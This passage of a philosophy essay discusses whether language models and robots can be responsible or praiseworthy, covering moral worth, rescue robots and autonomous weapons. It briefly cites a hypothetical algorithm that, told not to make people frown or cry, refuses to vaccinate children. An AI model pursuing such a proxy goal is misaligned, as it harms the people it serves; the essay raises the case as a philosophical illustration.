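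Keshet distinguishes more sharply between evaluating what a machine produces and holding the machine responsible for it. People can judge a language model's answer to be incorrect or immoral. But Keshet thinks a model could be responsible for the answer only if it could make commitments and regard its actions as its own, and that language models can do neither. A model generates text by calculating the probability of each possible next piece of text and picking one, often with some randomness. It may therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, but Keshet points out that this randomness isn't choice. A model might also say that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two answers.

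Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but it doesn't rule choice out either. The source of the probabilities is what matters. If a model is very likely to refuse to help with an attack *because* it has represented the harm the attack would do, randomness in the last step doesn't show that it ignored the harm. People also praise promise-keeping and then find reasons to break their own promises.

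Ho could use Keshet's distinction even if the argument about language models fails. He could say that people can evaluate the robot's conduct by moral reasons, and find it seriously deficient, without holding the robot responsible. That position would be consistent and fairly modest. But Keshet compares this kind of evaluation to judging that a prediction is correct, and someone who says that the robot *ought* to have saved the girl usually means more than that.

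### Credit for a rescue

Praise raises the same problem as blame. The litter robot with the bug saved the child's life, but it deserves no more credit than a floating branch would if she had grabbed it. If a rescue robot had saved her by working normally, the rescue would have been much less accidental, because the robot would have detected a child in danger and acted on that. Whether it would deserve any credit depends on what credit requires.

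Even people don't always deserve moral credit for doing the right thing. Markovits considers a rescuer who saves someone because he wants a reward. He does what he has most reason to do, but his action has no moral worth, meaning that he deserves no moral credit for it. On her account, an action has moral worth if the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right. The rescue is right because someone would otherwise die, but this rescuer acts for the reward. Véliz quotes a very similar account of praise from Arpaly and uses it to argue that algorithms are never praiseworthy.

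If these accounts are correct, Ho's robot deserves no credit for a successful rescue, because it doesn't act for any reason. But Ho can still claim that the girl's danger is a reason for the robot. The reward-seeker clearly had a reason to save the person in the water, and he conformed to it even though he acted for a different reason. In the same way, a robot could do everything that moral reasons require without any of its actions having moral worth.

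Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that the lack of moral worth matters a great deal when machines kill. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, they think that deploying autonomous weapons in war would be impermissible, even if the weapons made moral decisions as good as those of humans, because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare such a weapon to a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but does so because he hates their ethnic group. Many people would think it wrong to send him into battle, even if he never broke the rules of war.

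The comparison is imperfect, because the soldier acts for a terrible reason and the weapon acts for no reason. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to defend autonomous weapons. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some don't. Suppose that of every 100 killings by human soldiers, 90 are for the right reasons and 10 are out of hatred. 100 killings by machines would include neither kind. If avoiding killings out of hatred matters much more than ensuring that soldiers kill for good reasons, the machines are preferable in this respect. Human troops would clearly be better only if they were all ideal soldiers.

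Purves and his co-authors also compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. He is a closer match, and most people would be uneasy about deploying him too. But some of this unease may come from doubt that he will keep obeying the rules when nobody is watching. If we were certain he would, the objection would be weaker, though it might not disappear.

A machine's inability to act for the right reasons can also make its conduct less reliable. Véliz imagines a programmer who wants an algorithm not to make people suffer, so tells it not to make them frown or cry. The algorithm would then refuse to vaccinate children. Similarly, a rescue robot that responded only to splashing would miss a child who sank quietly. A person who cared about the child would notice that the splashing had stopped and be more worried. This is a serious practical problem, but it concerns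 how well the robot conforms to reasons, which engineers can measure and improve.

When the task is to save lives, moral worth seems much less important than success. Suppose a devoted lifeguard would save 90 of every 100 children who got into trouble in the pond, and a robot would save 95. Only the lifeguard's rescues would have moral worth, but the parents would still be right to prefer the robot, and a lifeguard who cared about the children would presumably agree.
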